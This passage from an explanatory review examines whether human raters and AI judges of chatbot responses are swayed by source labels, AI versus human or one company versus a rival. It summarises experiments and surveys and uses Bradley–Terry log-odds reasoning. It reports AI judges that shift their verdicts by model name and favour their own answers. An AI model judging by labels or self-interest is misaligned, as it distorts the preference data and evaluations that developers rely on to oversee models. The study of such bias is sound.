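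The footnote gives no figure for how often experts recognised a model. Even if experts did recognise models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in OpenAI's own test, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than a human professional's. That is evidence against a large penalty on rivals among these experts. A small penalty could easily go unnoticed, since nobody knows what Claude would have scored if its style had been unrecognisable.

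*GDPval* also compares finished models. Patwardhan and colleagues do not describe what raters see when OpenAI collects preference labels to train a reward model, and a company could set stricter or looser rules for those raters.

Surge AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, has described how it compared two OpenAI models. The rater talked to both at once, under the names "Model A" and "Model B", and Surge assigned the two letters at random for each new conversation. Without random assignment, a rater's opinion of a letter can carry over from one response to the next. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a medical study of three chatbots, the letters stayed the same through all 40 questions, and A was always OpenAI's GPT-5.3-mini. A reviewer who disliked A's first ten answers could rate the eleventh lower because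 of them, so the letter could influence ratings much as a company's name would, even if the reviewer didn't know who made A. The study describes its method as "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding", since reviewers could have recognised a model from its style, length or formatting.

Many academic evaluations give less detail than that. A 2024 review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, examined 142 studies in which people judged a model's output. Only 41 reported that the judges were blinded, 20 reported that they were not, and 80 gave no information. The review was mainly concerned with whether judges knew that a text came from an AI, so even fewer studies may have hidden which company's AI wrote it. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a 2026 checklist for medical studies of this kind, warns that existing beliefs about a specific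 model can unconsciously influence ratings, and that removing names may not be enough when the style is recognisable.

### Which raters have a rival?

Recognising a company's model can do harm only if the rater cares who made it. Employees of an AI company are the clearest example of raters who might care, because their jobs, and often the value of their shares, depend on its success. They also probably know their own model's habits better than outsiders do. A developer that asks its staff to compare a new model with a competitor's should assume that many will identify both, even without names. How strongly this affects their judgement is unknown.

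Contractors vary much more in what they know about their client. Those who worked on Bard and Gemini knew it was Google. Others may work through an intermediary and never learn who will use their labels, so they can't mark down a client's competitors out of loyalty. They may still like or dislike particular companies for personal reasons. OpenAI lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung among the previous employers of the experts who took part in *GDPval*. A former Google employee paid by OpenAI might favour either company or neither, so knowing who pays a rater isn't enough to tell which company they favour.

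Pay can also make raters look loyal to a client. A contractor has a motive to prefer the client's response if they earn a bonus when it wins, or if they merely suspect that the client likes to hear good news. Such contractors would mark down a rival's response without feeling any rivalry, and might stop if their pay no longer depended on the result. Raters showing reactive devaluation would sincerely think less of the rival's response, but their preference labels would look the same.

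Visitors to Arena are unpaid and choose to take part, so the site probably attracts people who follow AI closely and have favourites. Some users are strongly attached to a particular model. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of their posts. In 402 (27%), the writer expressed a personal bond with the model, such as companionship. Other users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around them, and felt that the change had wasted that effort. People who join a protest are not typical users, so the 27% doesn't measure how common such attachment is in general.

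The new model these users disliked was also made by OpenAI, so their loyalty could bias them towards the old version even when both models in a comparison come from the same developer. Fans are also better able than most raters to recognise their favourite model, because they have read so much of its writing. Hiding model names may therefore be least effective for the raters with the strongest loyalties.

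During the same dispute, someone built a website where visitors could compare responses from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without seeing which model wrote which. After several rounds of voting, visitors learned which model they had chosen more often. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, the results that visitors posted were divided, with a slight majority for one of the models. Both the visitors and those who posted results were self-selected. The site never showed the same responses to a second group with the names attached, so its results don't measure how many votes the names would have changed.

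## Do people rate a text lower when told that an AI wrote it?

People usually rate a text lower when told that an AI wrote it, but the size of the drop varies a great deal with the text and the question they answer about it. Researchers showed this by keeping a text the same and changing only whether the source label named a person or an AI. None of these experiments compares one AI company with another. They are still relevant to preference labels because they measure how much a source label alone can change a judgement, and three of them ask people to choose between two texts, as a rater does.

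### Choosing between a person's text and an AI's

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 choices from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Each choice was between a text written by a person and one written by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. The workers decided which version of a Wikipedia introduction was more readable, which summary of a news article was more relevant and clear, or which of two short essays better supported a claim. Some saw the texts labeled only 1 and 2, some saw true labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw those labels swapped.

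Without labels, the workers chose the human text a little less than half the time. True labels raised that share to between 61% and 65%, and swapped labels cut it to between 24% and 32%. When asked which text a person had written, the unlabelled group guessed right about half the time in two of the tasks and 57% of the time in the third. The workers could therefore barely tell the texts apart without labels, and many followed the labels even when they were false.

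The abstract says the workers preferred text labeled as human-written by over 30%, which is a relative increase. The share of votes rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 percentage points. In log-odds, true labels shifted the choice by about 0.6 to 0.7 and swapped labels by 0.7 to 1.0. Both shifts are at least twice the source shift of 0.3 in the invented example of the nervous speaker.

Those shifts may be overestimates. The workers typically earned 42 to 60 cents for a task that took three or four minutes, so they had little reason to read closely when they could rely on a label instead. The labels also made the purpose of the study fairly obvious, and some workers may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected. Only the unlabelled group had to guess the author before choosing, so the labels weren't the only difference between the groups.

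A second experiment used a more literary task and found a smaller effect. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which passage better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

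The human label in this experiment, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", identified the writer as a published author as well as a human. Some participants may have deferred to Queneau's reputation without being biased against AI. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels, but only on AI judges, so the figures for human participants still don't separate the two effects.

The smallest shift was in an experiment on everyday questions, which are closest to what people ask chatbots. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, gave 846 people questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, each with one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. People who couldn't see the sources chose the human answer 29% of the time, and those who could chose it 33% of the time. Both groups therefore favoured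 the AI answers, although the title suggests that users stop doing so once they know the source.

| Experiment and task | Human text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Log-odds shift, true labels | Log-odds shift, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | +0.66 | −0.72 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | +0.64 | −0.98 |
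| Zhu and colleagues, persuasive essays | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | +0.61 | −0.73 |
| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | +0.30 | −0.26 |
| Parshakov and colleagues, general questions | 29.3% | 32.9% | Not tested | +0.17 | Not tested |

After allowing for differences in people's age, education and so on, Parshakov and colleagues estimated the shift at 0.11, which was significant at the 5% level. However, they grouped people by gender to estimate the margin of error, which is unreliable with so few groups, so the true effect could be close to zero. It could also be larger than 0.11, because the AI answers were longer on average and some people in the unlabelled group may have recognised them. Those people would already have been reacting to the source, which would shrink the measured difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups.

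The effect was in the same direction in all three experiments, but true labels shifted ratings about four times as much in the first as in the last. Predictions of how an AI label will affect raters should therefore use a range rather than a single figure.

### Rating one text at a time

In other experiments, people score one text at a time. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 people without medical backgrounds rate their trust in answers to health questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the answers came from human professionals and half from GPT-4o. The researchers labeled each kind as human for some readers and as AI for others. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

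| Who wrote the answer | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Averaged over GPT-4o's and the professionals' answers, trust was 3.80 when the answers were labeled as human-written and 3.67 when they were labeled as AI-written, a difference of 0.13 points. The true author made more difference than the label, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 0.23 points higher than the professionals'. People gave their highest scores to AI answers that they thought a human had written.

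The paper reports a standardised label effect of 0.39 (p < 0.001) in the main text but 0.23 (p = 0.01) in the results table. The two figures seem to come from different statistical tests. Dividing the gap of 0.13 by the spread of the ratings gives about 0.2, so the smaller figure is safer to quote. The human label on the screen was "Human Professionals", according to the appendix, so here too part of the gap may reflect respect for expertise.

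The researchers also tracked where participants looked. Participants looked at the label more often when it named a human, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. This suggests that some of them trusted an answer because of its human label, but checked answers labeled as AI-written for themselves.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found a similar pattern when they asked people to spot bad reasoning. Each of 505 people in the United States judged 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment, which was human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance.

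The label made no clear difference to how people judged the sound comments, but it made a large difference for the comments with fallacies. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people rated the comments with fallacies 3.35 on average under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label. People who saw either of the labels that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, in a study that took most people under half an hour. They probably read less carefully because they trusted the author.

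The evidence is much broader for creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. People consistently rated writing lower when they believed an AI wrote or helped write it, largely because it seemed less authentic to them. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school of one of the researchers. Authenticity matters a lot in a poem but probably much less in an answer to a programming question.

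### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

If people rate a text lower when it is labeled as AI-written than when it is labeled as human-written, they could be marking AI down, marking humans up, or both. The distinction matters because raters usually compare two AI responses, where a bonus for human authors would not apply.

Experiments that include an unlabelled group can help show whether an AI label lowers ratings or a human label raises them. At the end of their study, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the commenter. Trust averaged 3.69 under the human label, 2.93 under the AI label and 2.83 with no label, so the AI label didn't lower trust compared with no label. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) reached the same conclusion in an experiment on content by professionals and by AI. Participants who didn't know the source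 preferred the AI's work. Disclosing the source narrowed the gap, mainly by raising opinions of the human work rather than lowering opinions of the AI's.

Unlabelled text may not be a neutral baseline, though, because readers may guess who wrote it. If people who read an anonymous comment in 2026 tend to assume that an AI wrote it, they will score it much as they would with an AI label, and a real penalty for AI will look like a bonus for humans. Nahar and colleagues' figures can't rule this out. The evidence favours a bonus for human authorship over a penalty for AI authorship, but not strongly enough to dismiss the penalty.

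### AI judges shown the same labels

Some developers now use AI judges instead of human raters, so three of these research teams gave the same task to language models and got conflicting results.

Haverals and Martin found that labels affected AI judges much more than people. Their 13 models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. The gap between the two labelled conditions was 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people, and all 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average. The effect persisted when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's name can't explain it.

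The labels changed both the models' choices and the reasons they gave. GPT-4's Cockney passage won 9 of 39 comparisons under its true label and 35 of 39 when the models were told a person had written it. Mistral Medium 3 criticized the passage as standard English with some slang under the true label, but called it "more natural and less forced" under the human label. In a larger study with 14 models as both writers and judges, swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in about a third of 5,846 pairs of verdicts.

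One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check. GPT-4's version broke it nine times. AI judges still chose that version in 23 of 36 cases when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labelled correctly. People chose it less often under the false label (6 of 33 cases) than under the true one (12 of 31). The numbers are small, but they suggest that people rely less on a label when the text gives them something definite to check.

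Sun, Wu and colleagues had eight models rate the health answers from their study. All eight gave higher trust ratings under the human label, in most cases by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also tried a meaningless label, "[TAG]", in the same position, and ratings under it were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. For AI judges, the effect therefore looks more like a penalty for the AI label than a bonus for the human label, the reverse of what Nahar and colleagues found in people.

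Nahar and colleagues found that the models they tested (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of the comments about the same under all five labels. No difference between any two labels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The conflict is more likely due to the task than to newer models being less biased, because Sun, Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A comment either contains a fallacy or doesn't, so a label has less room to influence that verdict than a judgment of trust or style. If an AI judge ignores source labels on one kind of question, a developer can't assume it will ignore them on others.

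### When the label makes no difference

The best evidence against a general AI penalty comes from a persuasion experiment in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

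The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose by about one point less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. Participants did notice the labels, since about nine in ten believed them.

This doesn't prove that the effect is zero, because the interval includes a loss of 2.9 points, nearly a third of the messages' total effect. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. But *Can AI Generate Useful Messages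 for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing stated intentions.

Within one experiment, an AI label can lower people's ratings of a text without much changing what they will give up to read it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half believed that the acclaimed author Jason Brown had written it, and half knew that it came from ChatGPT. The second group rated its quality 0.28 standard deviations lower. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of money from their bonus, or minutes of dull typing, to read the ending. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet even they offered no less when they knew the story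 was by AI.

Some of these measures concern the author more directly than others. A trust rating is partly a rating of the source, so a reader who trusts professionals more than AI can reasonably change it when the label changes. Nahar and colleagues' final question was explicitly about the commenter. Paying for the end of a story is less directly about the author, since the reader may only want to know what happens. Attitude change is even less so, because a reader can distrust an AI and still be persuaded by a fact it mentions.

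Labels strongly affect forced choices for a different reason. When one text is labeled human and the other AI, any bonus for the first and any penalty for the second combine to push raters toward the first. There is also no middle option, so raters who find the texts equally good still have to pick one, and the label is an easy way to decide. The texts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were close to evenly matched, so the labels could sway many choices.

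The type of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the message was, and the label didn't significantly change those ratings either. Their AI label described "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which sounds more competent than plain "AI Generated". The messages were also factual and concerned policies on which few people had firm views. An AI label probably lowers ratings less when it describes the AI as an expert and the text gives good reasons.

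Preference labels are forced choices about quality, so the experiments with paired texts are a better guide to them than the persuasion result. Unlike the participants in these studies, working raters usually have written guidelines and may spend half an hour on one comparison, as some Gemini contractors did. Both differences should make raters rely less on authorship labels, though nobody seems to have tested how much less.

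### What carries over to two AI responses

In nearly every comparison that a rater makes for a reward model or a ranking, an AI wrote both responses. Suppose that raters distrust AI in general, and that an AI label lowers the score of any response by the same amount, p. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − p) − (r_B − p)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The penalty cancels, however large it is, because it lowers both scores equally and only the difference between them matters. If the effect is instead a bonus for human authors, neither reply receives it, so the difference is still unchanged.

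A penalty for AI writing doesn't cancel out when a person wrote one of the texts. The Scale AI workers who tried to beat GPT-4 wrote human rewrites, and the experts in *GDPval* compared models' work with that of human professionals. If those experts recognised the models' style and marked it down by 0.3 in log-odds, a model whose work was exactly as good as a professional's would win only 43% of the time. That would make every model look worse against people, without favouring any company.

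If one answer says "I am Claude" and the other doesn't identify its source, a rater may penalise the first for being written by an AI, even though an AI wrote both. This is unlikely on most rating jobs, since raters know that they are comparing models.

The penalty may also vary between texts. The eye-tracking results suggest that people read more closely when they think an AI wrote the text, and closer reading lowers the rating of a response with a hidden mistake more than that of one without. Labeling both responses as AI-written could therefore widen the rating gap between a good response and a flawed one. That would change some preference labels, but it would count against the worse response regardless of which company's model wrote it.

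Naming the models could favour one company only if their names carry different penalties. If "ChatGPT" lowers a response's rating by 0.6 and a rival's name lowers it by 0.5, the shared 0.5 cancels and leaves a source shift of 0.1. The experiments with human and AI labels can't measure that difference. Haverals and Martin came closest when they named 14 models as authors, but they compared each model's passage only with Queneau's, not with another model's.

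## Do people rate an AI's answer lower when told that it comes from a rival?

People sometimes rate an AI's answer lower when told that it comes from a rival, but the label alone doesn't seem to be enough. People discount an AI's arguments when they hear that it is biased against their political party, and telling readers that Elon Musk's Grok wrote a fact-check split them along party lines. But telling Americans that a chatbot was Chinese made no clear difference to how much it persuaded them.

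No published experiment appears to have put competing companies' names on identical responses and asked working preference raters to choose the better one. The closest studies are about rivalry between countries or political parties, which probably arouses stronger feelings than rivalry between companies. Most of them also measured persuasion or trust rather than which of two responses people preferred.

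### An American chatbot and a Chinese one

The randomised test closest to this question is in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026). In April 2026, 403 American adults read a short introduction to a chatbot and then debated it. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both companies were invented, and everyone debated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

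Each participant rated their agreement with one of two claims, that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot argued against their view for three rounds, and then they rated their agreement again. On average, their ratings moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's position.

Participants also rated their trust in the model after reading the introduction but before the debate. The Chinese label lowered "human-like trust", which covers whether the model seems caring and honest, by 0.26 standard deviations. It made no difference to trust in how well the model does its job.

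A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small to detect one, so Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test and calculated a Bayes factor. In the equivalence test, a p-value below 0.05 means that the data rule out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more in either direction. A Bayes factor of 12 means that the results were 12 times as likely if the label made no difference as if it made one.

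| Measure | Effect of the Chinese label | Equivalence test (p) | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like trust, before the debate | 0.26 SD lower (p = 0.009) | – | – |
| Trust in function, before the debate | None detected | 0.003 | 20.1 |
| Change in attitude | None detected | 0.037 | 12.0 |
| Perceived objectivity, after the debate | None detected | 0.063 | 9.0 |
| Counterarguments by the participant | 0.23 SD fewer, not significant after correction | 0.304 | 1.5 |

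The evidence that the label had no effect is good for attitude change and a little weaker for objectivity, which narrowly missed the equivalence threshold. The result for counterarguing is inconclusive, because neither check supports the abstract's claim that the label did not affect it. The trend was also the opposite of reactive devaluation, since people argued back slightly less when they thought the chatbot was Chinese. Open hostility was rare under both labels, with only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaging the AI or its origin.

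With 403 people, the formula used for the Bayes factors cannot give a value much above 20, so the value for trust in function is about as high as possible. But the formula compares "no difference" with a wide range of possible differences, which tends to favour "no difference" when the true effect is small. For human-like trust, the label's one significant effect, the formula gives about 0.7. This favours a difference only slightly, so the effect is less secure than its p-value suggests.

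### What a debate can show about a choice

The experiment isolates the label well because the same model argued under both names, although its wording varied because it was replying to different people. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the model's name or country afterwards. Everyone in the final sample had therefore noticed the label, which should have made an effect easier to find.

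The main outcome, however, was the participant's own opinion about surveillance or social media, and someone can think a reply is well argued without changing their mind. The objectivity rating is closer to a rater's task because it concerns how the chatbot behaved in the conversation. But each participant talked to only one chatbot and never had to choose between two. When two responses are about equally good, a slight distrust of one company could decide which one a rater prefers, much as human and AI labels did in the forced-choice experiments.

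The study was also too small to exclude every effect that would matter to a company. By a common rule of thumb, one standard deviation equals about 1.8 in log-odds, so the equivalence limit of 0.28 corresponds to a source shift of about 0.5. A shift of that size would cut an evenly matched response's share of the choices from 50% to 38%. The test ruled out effects at least that large, but not the smaller shift of 0.3 in the example of the nervous speaker. The conversion is rough because the study measured changes of opinion, not preference labels.

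Some features of the design may have kept suspicion low. Both introductions praised the model as at the forefront of technology, and the company was invented, so participants couldn't have heard anything bad about it. China also had nothing obvious to gain from either debate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the label might matter more if the AI argued for something that would benefit its home country, as Gorbachev's supposed disarmament plan might have done. But most prompts that raters see don't involve the developer's interests, so results from these neutral topics probably apply fairly well to ordinary rating work.

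### When the source seems to take sides

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when they told people that it leaned towards the other party. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds over three rounds.

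Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models can have biases, which their developers try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

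Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the persuasive effect was 28% smaller (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%, or by about 0.6 in log-odds. People who saw the stronger warning also rated ChatGPT as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. That rating is closer to a judgement of quality than the change in belief is.

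Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general note about bias. The direction of the supposed bias therefore mattered, as reactive devaluation would predict. But all four groups talked to ChatGPT, so the company's name cannot explain the difference. The warnings gave people a specific reason to doubt what they were about to read, whereas the name "Gemini" above a response does not.

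DiGiuseppe and Robison's other results are mixed on whether hostility caused the drop. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, which looks like defending their own side. Yet the effect was not significantly larger among the strongest partisans or those who most distrusted the other party, who should have reacted most if hostility were the main cause. The effect could have been so widespread because people reasonably inferred that a biased source deserves less trust.

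Real product names can divide people too. In an experiment reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by AI models. When participants knew which model had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to those by Grok, but not to those by Perplexity, an AI search company's model. Of the human studies here, this one has the source labels most like those a rater would see, because it named actual competing products. Its outcome is less like a preference label, because participants judged whether claims were true instead of choosing the better of two fact-checks.

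Renault and colleagues also analysed about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those asking Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Yet Perplexity's name did not divide people in the experiment, so the politics of a product's users can be a poor guide to how people react to its name.

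An average can hide a split of this kind. Suppose seeing Grok's name raises the log-odds of choosing its answer by 0.3 for half the raters and lowers them by 0.3 for the other half. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the first half choose Grok 57% of the time and the second half 43%. The overall share is 50%, the same as it would be if the name had no effect on anyone.

### What surveys of users can add

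Several surveys about familiar AI products have found that people are more attached to those from their own country. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the Chinese model DeepSeek 3.44 for emotional trust and ChatGPT 3.18, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. For trust in the models' competence, the scores were 3.58 and 3.50, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations.

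In the American experiment, too, an AI's origin affected how well-meaning it seemed more than how capable it seemed. In China, the gap in emotional trust was 0.43 points among people with high confidence in their government's handling of AI and 0.09 among those with low confidence.

This is consistent with national loyalty, but the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the product. DeepSeek and ChatGPT write different answers, and one may suit Chinese users better. People in mainland China also often need a VPN or some other workaround to reach ChatGPT, which could make anyone like it less.

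Interviews give a better idea of why people prefer one country's products. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, 17 of the 20 AI users interviewed in Shanghai strongly preferred Chinese tools. A teacher said that choosing the Chinese chatbot Doubao "feels like supporting our own team". But for two others, being foreign gave ChatGPT an advantage on sensitive subjects. A graduate student who normally used DeepSeek preferred ChatGPT for complaints about her university because she thought the Chinese government wouldn't find out, and a lawyer found it more candid about the government's shortcomings.

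People can prefer a domestic AI model without being hostile to foreign ones if they believe it is more competent. In four studies reported in *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), consumers were more likely to adopt AI-written content from a domestic model when the content was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign country. If they had simply disliked foreign AI, they should have rated it lower on every subject. They assumed that a domestic model would be better at domestic subjects, and its advantage shrank when the foreign model's makers tried to adapt their model to the local market.

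People can also become loyal to the first product they try. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed AI chatbot users, recruited mainly through technology forums. The 100 ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, while the 39 who had started with another chatbot rated it at 2.82. Awan and colleagues interpret this as an anchoring effect, in which the first tool sets a person's expectations.

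That 1.34-point gap is large, but the survey didn't randomly assign people their first chatbot. Many who started with ChatGPT and disliked it have probably stopped using it and so no longer rate it, while those who started elsewhere may have wanted something that ChatGPT does badly. Loyalty to a single product also looks weak in the same survey. More than 80% of respondents used at least two chatbots, and average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was almost the same.

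Comparing Arena's named votes with its anonymous ones has a similar problem, because people who pick two models by name may ask different questions from people who vote anonymously. Matching the votes by subject would reduce this problem, but the voters would still be different people. The public blind test of GPT-4o against GPT-5 had no named votes to compare with its blind ones.

### Three predictions for raters

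Raters are most likely to mark down a rival's answer if they already see the other company as an opponent. Employees of a competing company have an obvious reason to see it that way, and contractors could come to do so because of politics. When DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment in the winter of 2025–26, most people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. But Trump was already calling AI "woke", and some left-wing organisers had started a "QuitGPT" campaign. If more people come to link AI companies with parties, a company's name could start to affect ratings as the warnings did in that experiment. A large group of contractors would probably include supporters of both parties, however, so raters might disagree more without consistently penalising one company.

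A famous rival's name could also raise a response's rating. Raters often can't check every claim, so they can rely on a company's reputation instead. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude's users rated it 4.00 out of 5 for technical tasks, while Gemini's users gave Gemini 3.19. A rater working for Google who shares that opinion might still give Claude's code the benefit of the doubt. The Scale AI workers who had to beat GPT-4 had likewise heard from their own employer that it was the model to beat. Language models can react this way too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), all three AI judges, two of them Claude's competitors, preferred Claude's texts when they saw the true names.

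Labels that suggest expertise don't always help, though. In a study of health advice described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants trusted an AI introduced as a specialised "AI nurse" no more than a general-purpose chatbot. They did find advice about freezing eggs to preserve fertility less credible when it had a conservative slant, whichever source it came from.

This supports the third prediction, that company names will change almost nothing because raters respond to the text. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the label's only significant effect came before participants had read anything from the chatbot, whereas raters judge a model only after reading its response. Raters also have guidelines to follow, and many have no reason to favour a company. Experts ranked Claude first in OpenAI's own *GDPval* test, which shows at least that a rival can win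 when graders may recognise its style.

For contractors judging everyday prompts, an average effect close to zero is the most plausible of the three, although the evidence can't rule out a shift of 0.3. Names should matter least when a rater can check the answer, such as by running code, and most when two answers are nearly equal or the subject is political. None of these experiments tested employees, whose ratings are harder to predict. They have the strongest reasons to want a competitor to lose, but they may also know best how good its model is.

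## Do AI judges change their verdicts when shown a model's name?

AI judges change their verdicts when a prompt names the model behind a text, but they don't consistently score rival models lower. In an experiment with 2025 models, all the judges favoured one company's name and penalised another's, whichever company had built the judge. In a larger 2026 experiment that used the models' true names, showing the names made judges favour their own answers slightly less.

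AI judges matter because they now supply many preference labels, as in NVIDIA's comparisons with Gemma 4. They are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can show a judge the same text under six names without the earlier names affecting later verdicts. Several teams have therefore tested AI judges by putting competing companies' names on the same texts, an experiment that is missing for working human raters.

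### Thirty blog posts under true and false names

Saraf and colleagues report the largest effects, in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts under four conditions: no names, true names, and two sets of false names. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts appeared as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's, and Claude's as ChatGPT's. The other set rotated the names the opposite way. The judges chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

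The table shows how often each judge chose its own post as the best of three.

| Judge | No names | True names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% (shown as Gemini's) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% (shown as Claude's) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% (shown as ChatGPT's), 18% (shown as Gemini's) |

Posts did better under Claude's name and worse under Gemini's, even when Gemini was the judge. The votes shifted by up to 50 percentage points, and ratings by up to 12 points out of 100. Judgments of informativeness changed the most with the name, while judgments of conciseness, which is easier to check, stayed about the same.

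Unlike the Jewish and Arab readers of the peace plan, the judges moved in the same direction under the same label, which suggests they were responding to reputation rather than rivalry. If rivalry were the cause, each judge would have marked down the other two names and spared its own. The models may have absorbed a view of each product from their training text. Under the first set of false names, Gemini mostly chose posts labelled Claude, and Claude mostly chose posts labelled ChatGPT. These results don't support Saraf and colleagues' claim that the judges favoured posts they took to be their own.

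The experiment is small, and the paper reports no significance tests. A figure such as 45.3% can't come from ten single votes, so the judges must have voted repeatedly or divided their votes, but the paper doesn't report how many votes they cast. Repeated votes on the same ten titles are also weak evidence about other texts. Each false set changed all three names at once, so a post could lose votes because a competing post had been given a more favored name. When Claude's posts appeared as Gemini's, for example, ChatGPT's appeared as Claude's.

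### Eight judges and 200 medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical AI service. They used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst. For 200 questions, the models ranked the same answers twice, once with the names hidden and once with the true names shown.

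The main measure was self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to rate its own responses above what other judges give them:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Judges rank the answers, with 1 as the best. If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the author's self-preference is 2. Good writing doesn't raise this figure, because all the judges rank the same answer. Across all 620 questions, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but its self-preference was only 0.97 because the other judges usually ranked those answers near the top too.

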